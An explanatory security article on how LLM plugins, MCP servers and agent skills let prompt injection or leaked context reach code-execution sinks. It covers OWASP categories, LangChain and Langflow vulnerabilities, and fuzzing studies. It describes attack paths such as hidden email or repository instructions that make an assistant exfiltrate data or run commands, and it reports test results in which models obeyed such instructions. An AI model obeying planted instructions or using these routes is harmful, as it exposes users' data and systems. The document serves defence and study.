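# Code execution and lateral movement through LLM plugins and leaked prompts

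## Plugins, hidden prompts and code execution: the terms and their history

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself it cannot look up a flight, open a file or send an email. Developers give it those abilities by connecting it to plugins, which are pieces of software that an application can call to fetch data or take actions. Vendors have several names for them, and "plugin" and "tool" mean the same thing. OpenAI added plugins to its chatbot, ChatGPT, in March 2023, and most large AI products now have some version of them.

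A chatbot without tools can write something false or offensive. Once other programs act on its text, it can also delete records, send out a password or run an attacker's code on a company's server, and the attacker may then be able to reach the rest of the network from that server. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from older kinds of software, though a few terms are new.

### One request, step by step

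Before every call to the model, an application puts together one long text, the context. It usually begins with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Descriptions of the available tools follow, then the conversation so far, any documents the application has retrieved, and the user's latest message. The user sees only a small part of this text, and the rest is the hidden context.

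*LLM Platform Security*, by Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, explains how plugins work using an early ChatGPT plugin from the travel site Kayak. Kayak supplied two files. A manifest described the plugin in ordinary English, once for the user and once for the model. A specification listed the requests that Kayak's server would accept, with a line of English on each request's purpose and the data it needed.

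Suppose a user who has switched on the Kayak plugin asks for a flight from Boston to Lisbon on 3 May. ChatGPT has already placed the plugin's description and the list of requests it accepts in the model's context. The description mentions searching for flights, so the model will probably output a tool call, which is a short block of text in a fixed format that names the flight-search function and gives the two cities and the date. Ordinary software on OpenAI's side reads the block and sends the request to Kayak. Kayak's server runs the search and returns a list of flights. OpenAI's software adds the list to the context and calls the model again, and this time the model writes an answer for the user.

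The model only wrote text, which a program with its own network access and permissions then acted on. The model's text also determined which data left the platform. Iqbal and colleagues note that a request could include details the user had never typed, such as their country and state.

An agent is an LLM that chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes agents as calling the model repeatedly with the output of earlier calls. One bad tool result early in the task can therefore affect every later step.

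### Instructions and data in the same text

A programmer can send a database the query through one channel and a customer's name through another, and the database will never run the name as a command, whatever characters it contains. An LLM receives the system prompt, Kayak's list of flights and the user's question through the same channel, as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments). Applications put markers around the parts, and developers train models to give the system prompt priority. These measures help, but the priority is only a learned tendency, and text in the wrong place can still override it.

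MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, classifies prompt injection as a form of command injection, an old family of flaws in which a program treats outside text as a command. Its example is an application that asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two catalogue numbers. If a user enters a valid number in the second box and adds a request for a pirate poem about parrots, the chatbot may well answer in pirate verse. This application can easily prevent the attack by checking that each box contains only a catalogue number. Most LLM applications can't use this fix because they are designed to accept free text.

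A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it into the application, and indirect if it arrives in something the model reads for the user, such as a web page, a file or a tool result. The user may never see an indirect injection. MITRE cites a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, *Not what you've signed up for*, that demonstrated indirect injection against real applications.

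OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail. The developer has picked a mail plugin that can send messages as well as read them. An attacker sends the user an email that directs the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker, and the user does nothing except receive the email.

Legitimate plugins have used the same mechanism. When Iqbal and colleagues tried AutoInfra1, a ChatGPT plugin for managing remote servers, its reply contained instructions for the model to tell the user that setup was incomplete, have them run a certain command on their server, and then ask for the output. The plugin's developer relied on the model obeying text in a tool result, just as an attacker does.

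A prompt leak discloses hidden context to someone not meant to see it. In another of MITRE's examples, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its system prompt. A user asks what it knows about the secret, and the agent reveals the token at the end of a joke about a chicken. According to MITRE, instructing the agent to refuse such questions lowers the risk, but keeping the secret out of the prompt lowers it further. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* says developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or as a security control. It also describes a scenario in which a leak leads to code execution.

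### From a tool call to a whole network

The harm an injection can do depends on where the model's output goes. In security engineering, a sink is the point in a program where text takes effect as a command, a query, code or a network request. In an application whose most dangerous sink is a chat window, MITRE observes, an injection could put a racial slur on the screen. If a code interpreter receives the output, the result could be remote code execution.

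Arbitrary code execution is an attacker's ability to run code of their choice on a machine. Remote code execution (RCE) is the same ability over a network. In many applications, an attacker can do this only by exploiting a programming mistake. Once reported, a mistake of this kind in a particular product usually gets a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Coding agents run commands by design, so an attacker who controls an agent's instructions may not need a mistake in the code.

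Developers try to limit the damage with a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain the code that runs in it. A sandbox might be a virtual machine with limited internet access and no access to the user's files. How well it works depends on what the developer leaves inside. If it holds a working password for the company's cloud account, an attacker can use the password without breaking out of the sandbox. Developers can reduce this risk by following the older principle of least privilege, which is to give each component only the access its task needs. A compromised component's blast radius is the set of systems and data an attacker can reach from it.

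Lateral movement is an attacker's progress from the first compromised machine or account to others. Attackers often use credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that they find along the way. Some attackers only want to copy data. Others finish by running ransomware, software that encrypts the victim's files, and demand payment for the decryption key. They often threaten to publish stolen copies as well.

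### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP servers and skills

Iqbal and colleagues studied the first generation of plugins within months of its launch. They read the manifests and specifications of 268 plugins from OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023, and of a few later ones, and, without attacking anyone, tried out those that looked risky. They counted plugins whose behaviour an attacker could exploit, whether or not the developer meant any harm, so their figures do not measure how many plugins were malicious.

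On that basis they found 35 plugins that could have harvested user data and 27 that could have hijacked a user's account on another service. Six could have taken over the ChatGPT session itself, through text in a plugin's description or its responses. Only two, AutoInfra1 and ChatSSHPlug, could have led to control of the user's machine. AutoInfra1 had users install its access key on their servers, and ChatSSHPlug asked for a password or private key. A third plugin, PDF Exporter, sent whole conversations to its developer's server to turn them into documents. In the researchers' test, the conversation included a server password they had just typed in for a different purpose.

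OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. The researchers held that the issues endangered users, plugins and the platform. The two sides were partly addressing different risks, since a user who gives a server key to a stranger's plugin has a serious problem even if ChatGPT is unaffected.

OpenAI retired these plugins in April 2024, but the idea had already spread. In June 2023 OpenAI had introduced function calling, which let developers describe their own functions to a model and get back structured tool calls for their programs to run. In November 2024 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that many AI applications use to connect to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to any application that supports the standard. Anthropic introduced agent skills in October 2025. A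 skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when it is needed for a task.

All of these still use the loop from the Kayak example. The bigger change is where the code runs. Kayak's plugin ran on Kayak's computers, and a plugin of that generation could control a user's machine only if the user gave it access or installed something. An MCP server can run on the user's computer with the user's permissions, and a skill's scripts run in whatever environment the agent uses. This can spare an attacker the separate step of gaining access to the user's machine.

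### How OWASP reclassified the risks

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is the list developers and vendors cite most often in this field, and its categories have changed with the technology. In the 2023 edition, plugins had their own entry, *LLM07*, titled Insecure Plugin Design. In it, OWASP warned that models called plugins automatically and that plugins were likely to accept free text from the model without checking it, with consequences up to remote code execution. Its examples included a plugin that accepts raw database commands instead of separate values, and one that treats everything from the model as though the user had written it. The entry covered plugins that developers build themselves, while third-party plugins came under supply chain risks.

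The 2025 edition, which OWASP (2024) announced in November 2024, dropped that category. Most of its content is now under Excessive Agency, which was already a category in 2023 and rose from eighth place to sixth, as HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025* shows. OWASP attributes excessive agency to tools that can do too much, permissions that are too broad, and actions taken without approval. One of its examples, a plugin that is meant to run one specific shell command but fails to block others, would also fit the older category. The old concern with unchecked text also overlaps with Improper Output Handling, which covers applications that pass on a model's output without checking it enough.

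The emphasis shifted from whether a plugin's code was sound, in the 2023 entry, to what the model could do through the plugin if it misbehaved, whatever the cause, in the 2025 entry. The 2025 remedies for the mail assistant do not require the model to recognise the malicious email: a plugin that can only read, a login that permits only reading, or a user who approves each message before it is sent.

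The third edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10 came out in early August 2026. It renamed System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure to reflect a wider scope. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security vendor, the category now covers tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and developer instructions as well as the system prompt. The new edition treats exposure mainly as an amplifier of other attacks and rates its severity from informational to critical. The ranking is based three-quarters on a vote by practitioners and one-quarter on recorded incidents.

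| Category | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Insecure Plugin Design | 7 | – | – |
| System Prompt Leakage, from 2026 Hidden Context Exposure | – | 7 | 8 |
| Insecure, from 2025 Improper, Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

OWASP (2026) published a supporter's statement that ranks Excessive Agency third, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the whole list in the same order as Invicti.

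Improper Output Handling, in the last row of the table, fell further than any other category in 2026, yet its scope grew. Invicti reports that the category now explicitly covers terminals and code editors that act on control characters in a model's output, and programs that automatically fetch links the model has written. Its tenth-place ranking reflects priorities across all LLM applications, including many that never run code, but a sink that accepts the model's output unchecked is still one of the most direct routes to code execution.

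OWASP keeps a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, for systems in which the model acts using its own tools and memory. Real attacks involve risks from both lists. A full attack goes through the following stages, though many attacks stop early and some skip a stage.

1. Entry: the attacker's input reaches the application through a plugin or a hijacked agent, sometimes with the help of a leaked prompt.
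2. Code execution: that input, or the model output it causes, arrives at a sink that runs it.
3. Credential theft: the attacker collects passwords, keys and tokens from the compromised machine.
4. Lateral movement: the attacker uses them to get into other machines and accounts.
5. Ransomware or full compromise: the attacker encrypts the victim's systems, or controls enough of them to do so at will.

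## How a plugin turns model output into running code

An attacker's text becomes running code when a program executes what the model wrote, usually through a few ordinary lines in the application. Security researchers analyse these flaws with ideas much older than LLMs. Text from outside enters a program at a source, and the analyst treats it and everything the program computes from it as tainted. If tainted text reaches a sink, such as a function that executes code, without passing a check that makes it safe, the program has a taint-style vulnerability.

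### From the prompt to the sink

*Make Agent Defeat Agent*, a 2025 study of open-source agents by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, illustrates the path with a request to calculate 1+1. As in the Kayak example, the model writes a tool call, which names a tool called calc and gives it the argument "1+1". The agent's software then passes the argument to calc. Up to this point the software has only moved text, and the danger depends on what calc does with the argument.

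The same researchers found a flaw in a popular agent's document search tool, which checked the user's permissions before searching. For certain inputs, the tool passed part of the search text to eval, a built-in function that runs text as Python code. An attacker could ask in plain English for a permission-checked search and supply code as the search text. When the researchers tried this with a harmless test command, the model selected the tool and copied the command into the argument as it would any other search text, so they didn't need to trick it. The developers have since patched the flaw.

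The attacker doesn't have to be the user. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, a November 2026 census of agent skills, describes a skill that sends excerpts from an e-book to an LLM, asks for a Python function to scan the book, and runs whatever the LLM returns. An attacker can hide an instruction in the book's text that makes the model return the attacker's code along with the function.

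### One calculator, built two ways

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for 15% of 2,480, plus 96, and the chatbot has a calculator plugin.

The plugin can have the model translate the question into a line of Python, then pass that line to eval. For this question the line would be 0.15 * 2480 + 96, and Python would return 468. But Python can also open files, read the settings where servers often keep their keys, and start a shell, the program that accepts operating-system commands. If an attacker gets the model to write a line that does one of those things, eval runs it with the plugin's own permissions. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a scenario in which a user of a maths website gets the model to write code that encrypts the site's database.

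The other way is to treat the model's text as arithmetic. The plugin reads it character by character and accepts digits, decimal points, brackets and the four operators. Any other character produces an error. If the text is a valid expression, the plugin builds a tree of numbers and operations and evaluates it with its own routines for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. The answer is again 468.

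An attacker who controls every character the model writes can run any Python program through the first calculator, but can only choose which arithmetic expression the second one evaluates. The second calculator's language has no letters or quotation marks, so an expression can't refer to the command or function needed to start a shell. Its evaluator also has no step that opens a file or starts a program, so no expression can make it do either. The attacker could still make it return the wrong answer or slow it down with a very long expression, though a length limit would prevent the slowdown.

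This protection holds whatever the model outputs, but only while the calculator stays this narrow. If a developer later adds support for named functions by passing the text to eval, the original problem returns. Eval can be safe if its input is checked strictly enough. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that BiSheng, an open-source agent platform, passed only specific numeric values to some of its eval calls, and they judged those calls secure. They also found seven exploitable flaws elsewhere in BiSheng.

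A list of forbidden words is a weak defense, because a general-purpose language offers many ways to reach the same file and whoever writes the list has to think of all of them. *TaintP2X*, a 2026 paper by He, Wang and colleagues, examined AnyNode, a ComfyUI component that runs Python written by a model. AnyNode's filter rejected code containing certain dangerous functions. The researchers got the model to write code that used a file function missing from the list, and the code created a file on the host machine.

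### Shells, databases, templates and stored objects

Other sinks have the same problem. For example, if a plugin builds a shell command by pasting the model's text into a longer string, an attacker can add a second command. Researchers at the security company Snyk found this flaw in aws-mcp-server, an MCP server that runs commands for Amazon's cloud (CVE-2025-5277). Such servers often run on a developer's own computer, where an outsider can't connect to them. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) explains how a prompt injection can still reach them. The attacker plants an instruction in a file in a code repository. After the developer's coding assistant reads the file, a harmless request to list cloud storage produces a tool call with an extra command attached. That command runs with the server's permissions and may be able to use the developer's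 cloud credentials.

Developers can often avoid the shell by starting a fixed program and passing it each value as a separate argument. He, Wang and colleagues counted some such calls among their detector's false alarms.

Databases are harder to protect. The usual defence against SQL injection, in which an attacker's text changes a database query, is to keep the query separate from outside values. But many LLM applications exist to let users ask any question of a database, so the model has to write the query itself. A plain request for everything in the users table can become a valid query that returns it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian therefore recommend limiting what a query can do, for example with a read-only database login and a list of the tables it may read.

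A template engine fills the blanks in a page or message, and many can also evaluate expressions inside the template. If an application puts the model's text into a blank, the engine treats it as data. One agent used the model's text as the template itself, so the engine evaluated any expressions in it, and an attacker could use this to run operating-system commands.

Deserialisation means rebuilding program objects from stored data. Some storage formats let the data specify code to run during the rebuilding, so opening a malicious file can be enough to run its code. CVE-2024-11394 was a flaw of this kind in Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library. A crafted model file could run code as the library loaded it, without any prompt or LLM output.

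### The first cases, in LangChain

LangChain is an open-source library for building LLM applications. In 2023 it included ready-made plugins called chains. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* reported that the company's AI red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, had exploited three of these plugins.

The llm_math chain, a calculator, asked the model for Python code to solve a maths problem and ran the result, so an attacker could run their own code by telling the model to repeat it. This flaw, CVE-2023-29374, scored 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. APIChain let the model choose the address of a web request. This allowed server-side request forgery (SSRF), where an attacker makes a server fetch something for them, often from an internal system they can't reach themselves. SQLDatabaseChain ran database queries that the model had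 written.

All three plugins relied on a prompt template to keep the model on its task. NVIDIA called it naive to assume that a template about maths would produce only maths. Since a user can influence everything the model writes, its output should be trusted no more than the user's own text.

Someone outside NVIDIA publicly reported the calculator flaw to LangChain on 30 January 2023, before NVIDIA noticed it, and two more reports followed in February. LangChain did not fix the flaw quickly, so NVIDIA requested a CVE at the end of March. LangChain version 0.0.141 stopped the exploit NVIDIA had found. NVIDIA reported the other two flaws on 20 April, and both still appeared exploitable in version 0.0.193 when it published its findings. LangChain's developers removed all three chains from the core library.

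NVIDIA recommends a strict version of least privilege, in which each call to an outside service has the lowest level of access held by anyone who contributed text to the prompt. If an assistant has just read an email from a stranger, its next tool call should be able to do only what the stranger could do.

### How many frameworks and applications were vulnerable

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, published by Liu, Deng and colleagues in October 2024, describes the first systematic search for these vulnerabilities. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts at functions that execute code or commands and traces their callers back to a function that application developers use to pass in a user's request. An attacker's text may not reach the end of such a route, so the researchers checked each one by hand.

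They searched 11 frameworks, the libraries developers use to build LLM applications, and found 51 routes. These led to 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The paper's abstract attributes the flaws to all 11 frameworks, but its detailed list omits Auto-GPT, which ran its code in a Docker container, a form of sandbox. One vulnerable component was another calculator, in the Griptape framework. Framework developers confirmed 17 of the flaws, and 13 CVEs followed. Some older summaries, such as *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023), give the preprint's smaller count of 13 flaws in six frameworks.

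The team then tested 51 web applications, 24 with public source code and 27 without. They first checked whether each application was really running code, because a model can invent convincing output. They asked each one to compute the hash (a digital fingerprint) of a random string, decode some text and solve a long calculation, which the models of the time could rarely do unaided. Twenty applications got at least two of the three right.

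The researchers' attacks succeeded against 17 of the 51. Sixteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed SQL injection. The researchers could gain full remote control of 14 servers, and administrator rights on four of those. Seven of the 16 code-execution attacks worked with a simple request, and the other nine needed extra steps to get past the model's instructions or restrictions on the code.

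A success rate of one third is high, but the team had picked applications that were likely to use a vulnerable framework. The results also depended heavily on access to the source code. The attacks worked on 14 of the 24 applications with public code and on three of the other 27. Many attacks failed for reasons unrelated to security, since 13 applications were broken and ten couldn't run code. Only two applications were clearly protected by a security measure. They ran the model's Python in the visitor's browser, so an attacker's code never reached the server.

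LLMSmith's method also produces many false alarms. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran it on 20 popular open-source agents, only ten of its 342 reports were real vulnerabilities. Their own tool, AgentFuzz, fuzzes running agents, meaning it feeds them many generated inputs and watches for failures. An LLM reads the names of the functions that lead to a sink and writes a request likely to trigger them. AgentFuzz sends the request, measures how close the agent came to the sink, and rewords the request or changes the data in it. It reports a flaw only when a test payload reaches the sink.

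AgentFuzz found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the 20 agents, and the researchers confirmed that all were exploitable. The researchers had received 23 CVEs by the time of publication. To estimate what the tool had missed, they examined 83 of the sinks it had not flagged. Users had no control over the input in 78 cases, strict checks protected four, and one was a real flaw. The researchers also noticed that many developers had put their defence in the prompt. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, instructed its model to reject requests with potential security risks, whereas conventional software would check the input in code.

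Running every program is slow, so He, Wang and colleagues returned to analysing source code, this time starting from the model's output. Their tool, TaintP2X, traces that output to see whether it reaches any of 236 dangerous functions. It then uses an LLM to discard cases where outsiders can't influence the prompt or where the code already has an adequate check. TaintP2X found 27 of 35 known flaws, compared with 17 for LLMSmith and seven for AgentFuzz, although the two older tools could not analyse many of the cases.

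A model call complicates this kind of tracking because text in a prompt may not affect the output. Cheng (2026) classified how prompt inputs carry through to outputs. In files where some inputs did not affect the output, using the classification reduced the code left to examine by an average of 15%.

He, Wang and colleagues ran TaintP2X on 4,772 GitHub projects that contained both a model call and a dangerous function. It reported 101 paths in 75 projects (1.6%), and 74 of the paths led to code or command execution. The team sent 40 reports to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by publication. In one case, the coding tool gpt-engineer was supposed to change files only inside its workspace. It checked the start of each file path before resolving the parts that mean "go up a folder", so the model could write a file outside the workspace.

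The November census of skills found a similar proportion. Its automated analysis flagged 848 skills (1.74%) for a possible path from the agent's input to a command or code sink, and the researchers confirmed 315 as exploitable (about 0.65% of all skills). Those low rates are a better guide to the typical project than LLMSmith's one in three, although a single flaw in a popular framework can affect every application that uses the vulnerable function.

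### How much the choice of model matters

An attack reaches the sink only if the model passes it on, and the model may refuse. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested this in April 2026 using TicketOracle, a concert website they built with a deliberate SSRF flaw. Its assistant had one tool, which fetched any web address the model supplied. The same server had an administrative interface that accepted connections only from the server itself, so an outsider could reach it only through the assistant.

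The researchers tried each attack ten times on seven models. Four came through the chat. For the fifth, they added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt and told the model to refuse all others, then planted instructions in a concert review that the assistant would read for another user.

| Model | Probe internal ports | Read user records | Delete data | Delete data, no visible reply | Planted review, stricter prompt |
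|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Successful attacks out of ten.*

The stricter prompt stopped all four chat attacks on every model. But Llama followed the planted review in every trial, up from six of ten under the original prompt. The stricter prompt may not have caused that increase, because the researchers had also rewritten the review to claim that the list of permitted addresses had changed.

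The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are encouraging, but the tests were limited. The researchers used fairly simple injections and did not refine them against models that resisted. They also ran each set of ten trials in a single conversation, so one refusal could have made the next more likely. Even when a model refuses, the flaw remains, and an attacker could exploit it with better wording or after the developer switches models. The researchers prefer a fix that works like the safe calculator. The model supplies an event's identifier, and the application checks it and builds the web address.

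### Flaws that need the model and flaws that do not

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of flaw that earlier datasets had mixed together. An attacker can exploit an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability only if a model takes part, by writing the code, choosing the tool or producing text that another program handles unsafely. LangChain's calculator is an example. An LLM-ecosystem vulnerability is an ordinary flaw in LLM software, such as the file-loading bug in Transformers, and an attacker could exploit it with the model switched off. Three of the 20 flaws that LLMSmith found needed no prompt, and two of those were in Langflow, a visual tool for building LLM applications.

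The team collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components. Five researchers reconstructed how each attack worked and kept 116 cases for their dataset, LiLCVE. The attack needed the LLM in 41 of these cases and not in the other 75. Although the researchers left doubtful cases out of the 41, the small number still suggests that most security flaws in this software are familiar ones. In an earlier dataset of 1,229 vulnerabilities, they found only 11 that needed the LLM.

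Of the 41 flaws, 20 involved running code or expressions that the model had generated, and seven involved running its database queries. Another seven involved the model's choice of tools or arguments, four involved unsafe display of its output, and three involved the software that parses its output. The share rated critical was 51.2%, larger than in any comparison group, though the paper's abstract and main text disagree on the size of the difference. A high share is unsurprising because almost half the flaws led to code execution.

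These flaws were also harder to repair automatically. The researchers tried 20 combinations of repair agent and model, which fixed an average of 25.8% of the LLM-in-the-loop flaws, 10.8 percentage points lower than for ordinary flaws. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and newer ones may do better.

In the LlamaIndex framework, a query written by the model could attach a new database and so create files on the server (CVE-2024-12911). The repair agent blocked the word "attach", but this fix failed because it also rejected harmless queries containing the word. The framework's developers instead used a database engine feature that denies the action itself, however the query is worded.

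## Flaws in plugin servers that need no help from the model

Attackers don't need an LLM to exploit most of the flaws that Ma, Rong and colleagues reconstructed. Many of these are in plugin servers, which accept requests over a network like any other web server. An attacker who can send a request directly to one doesn't need to plant instructions for the model or worry that it will refuse. The same request will usually work every time, so attackers can automate it and try it on every server they find.

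Langflow, the best-documented case, is an open-source web application in which people build agents and workflows, called flows, by connecting visual components. Each component is a piece of Python code that users can edit and the server runs. Naveen Sunkavally, a researcher at the security company Horizon3, pointed out in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (2025) that Langflow therefore gives every logged-in user remote code execution as a feature, and that it has no sandbox by design. The login is then the main barrier to a stranger taking full control of the server.

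### The code checker with no login

CVE-2025-3248 was a flaw in the Langflow endpoint (a web address that accepts one kind of request) for checking the code of custom components. Anyone who could reach the server could use the endpoint without an account.

The checker picked out the function definitions in the submitted code and ran them to see whether they were valid. Running a Python definition creates the function without running the code inside it, but Python immediately evaluates expressions in some other parts of the definition, such as the default values of the function's inputs. An attacker could put code there, and the server would run it. Sunkavally used this to read the server's settings, which included the username and password of the Langflow superuser, the account with full administrative rights.

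Horizon3 reported the flaw on 22 February 2025, and Langflow released a fix, version 1.3.0, on 31 March. By 9 April, when more than 500 Langflow servers were reachable from the internet, someone else had published an exploit. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's entry, *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*. Attackers have since used it in ransomware campaigns, as the technology blogger Rod Trent notes in *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (2026).

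### Why adding a login was not enough

Version 1.3.0 required a login for the code checker, but the checker still ran the code it received. The release also left other ways to make the server run submitted code. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langflow package* describes a separate endpoint that built flows without requiring a login. A visitor could send their own flow data with the request, and the server would run the Python in it instead of the flow stored in its database.

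A larger problem was the auto-login setting, which signs in every visitor as a superuser without asking for a password. This is convenient for a developer alone on a laptop, but dangerous on a server that strangers can reach. NVD's *CVE-2026-9103 Detail* says that in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, the auto-login endpoint gave out long-lived superuser tokens without authentication if the setting was on, which was the default.

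The code checker still ran whatever a logged-in user sent it. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, described this as a separate flaw in July 2026, and cvemon's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026) lists it with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. A third record, *CVE-2026-9198* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, covers the two flaws in combination. An attacker first asked the auto-login endpoint for a superuser token, then used the token to submit code to the checker. On a default installation, the 2025 fix had therefore added only one request to the attack. In August 2026, CISA listed the combined flaw as exploited.

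The next repair changed the checker itself. According to the security company Resecurity, version 1.10.1 only compiles the submitted code, which catches syntax errors without running anything. This is the same kind of fix as making the calculator parse arithmetic instead of passing it to eval, and it works regardless of who is logged in.

Operators who had turned auto-login off could still be exposed. Horizon3's advisory *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* explains that Langflow created a superuser account with a default name and password while auto-login was on. Langflow was supposed to remove the account when the operator turned auto-login off, but it kept the account if anyone had used it. In version 1.10.1 and earlier, an attacker could then log in with the default password.

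### The two flaws IBM disclosed in October 2026

IBM published another bulletin on 28 October 2026. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that it covered four flaws in Langflow, two of which scored 9.8 and could be exploited without an account. CVE-2026-93680 lets an attacker bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run code on the server. Both affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and IBM offered no workaround for operators who couldn't upgrade to 1.13.0.

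The bulletin gives few details. It describes one of the flaws as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control" and says another allows remote code execution through MCP tool enumeration. Langflow can offer its flows as tools to other AI applications through MCP. Enumeration is the routine request an application sends to get a list of a server's tools.

Trent matches the first description to CVE-2026-93680 and the second to CVE-2026-110186. According to Trent, earlier fixes had shortened the life of the auto-login tokens, but the server still issued them to anonymous visitors. An attacker could use a token to reach Langflow's MCP tools, create a flow containing their own Python component, and have the server run it.

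This explanation is plausible, but IBM has not confirmed it. A public module for Metasploit, a widely used security-testing program, cites CVE-2026-93680, the authentication bypass, but it only connects to a server's MCP endpoint without credentials and lists the tools; it doesn't run any code. The module's author tested it with auto-login on. IBM's bulletin doesn't say whether servers with auto-login off are also vulnerable, so an operator can't safely assume that turning it off is enough.

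Langflow 1.13.0 turned auto-login off by default. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, also advises anyone whose server was open to the internet to treat the keys stored on it as stolen and replace them. Those keys often give access to model providers and databases, so an attacker who has already copied them can still use them after Langflow is upgraded.

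Trent wrote on 3 December that, as of early November, nobody had publicly confirmed attacks using the October flaws. Langflow's record suggests operators should not count on this lasting. The Hacker News counted six other Langflow flaws in CISA's catalogue at the end of October, and IBM published records for 29 more on 29 October. cvemon's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026) describes another flaw, disclosed on 3 December, which requires an account to exploit and also affects version 1.13.0.

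The repairs kept falling short because most of them closed only one path to a server that still ran its users' Python by design. A sandbox around the components would limit the damage from the next login flaw, whichever endpoint it affected.

### A survey of 273 MCP servers

Langflow is only one product, and its function is unusually risky. Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) looked more widely in *ToFu*, testing open-source MCP servers with a fuzzer of the same name. They found 253 flaws affecting 343 tools on 118 servers. There are fewer flaws than tools because several tools can share the same faulty code.

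Conventional fuzzers look mainly for crashes, which many of these flaws don't cause. Suppose a tool is described as reading files within a workspace folder. If an attacker requests a file outside that folder, a faulty tool will return the file's contents normally. ToFu detects the flaw by comparing the tool's behaviour with its description.

GPT-4.1 first reads a tool's description, selects the relevant checks from a set of 74, and helps write the first test inputs. The fuzzer then varies these inputs for 60 seconds per tool, always keeping to the format the tool expects. On Python servers, ToFu records the files opened, programs started and connections made. On all servers, it checks whether the tool accepted a hostile input that it should have rejected. For this check, GPT-4.1 decides in advance whether the tool should reject such an input, return something harmless such as an empty list,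 or accept it. Ordinary code then applies that rule to the results.

ToFu reported 508 candidates. The researchers reproduced them and read each server's code to learn what it was meant to do, so that they wouldn't count intended behavior, such as a script runner running scripts, as a flaw. They rejected 103 candidates as harmless and removed 152 duplicates.

| Type of flaw | Number | What an attacker could do |
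|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Have the tool return their text unescaped, which may run as a script if a web page displays it |
| Path traversal | 64 | Reach files outside the permitted folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Put false entries in the server's logs |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Make the server contact an address it shouldn't, such as one on an internal network |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | Obtain sensitive data from what the tool sends out |
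| Operating-system command injection | 3 | Run commands on the server |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Find data that the tool failed to delete |

More than two thirds of the flaws are reflected output or log injection, which rarely let an attacker take over a machine by themselves. Only three directly allow command execution. The 64 path traversal flaws may matter more in practice, since a tool that reads outside its folder could expose stored passwords, and one that writes there could replace a program. During the tests, one server deleted files outside its workspace on the researchers' machine, and another closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened.

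The published vulnerability records look much worse. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 119 CVE records and confirmed 24 as MCP flaws by February 2026. Most were rated critical or high, and most involved command injection, path traversal or remote code execution. Reporting probably explains part of the difference, because researchers have more reason to request a CVE for a server takeover than for a false log entry.

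The survey's sample is also selective. Ananto and colleagues began with 13,875 catalogue records and kept Python and JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars. Many of these wouldn't start or needed an account with an outside service, which left 273 servers. The 118 servers with flaws are 43% of that group, but the figure may not apply to commercial servers that require credentials. The 343 affected tools are a tenth of the 3,405 in the sample. However, only about 1,500 tools ran in each of the team's repeat runs, so the share of tested tools with a flaw is probably above a fifth.

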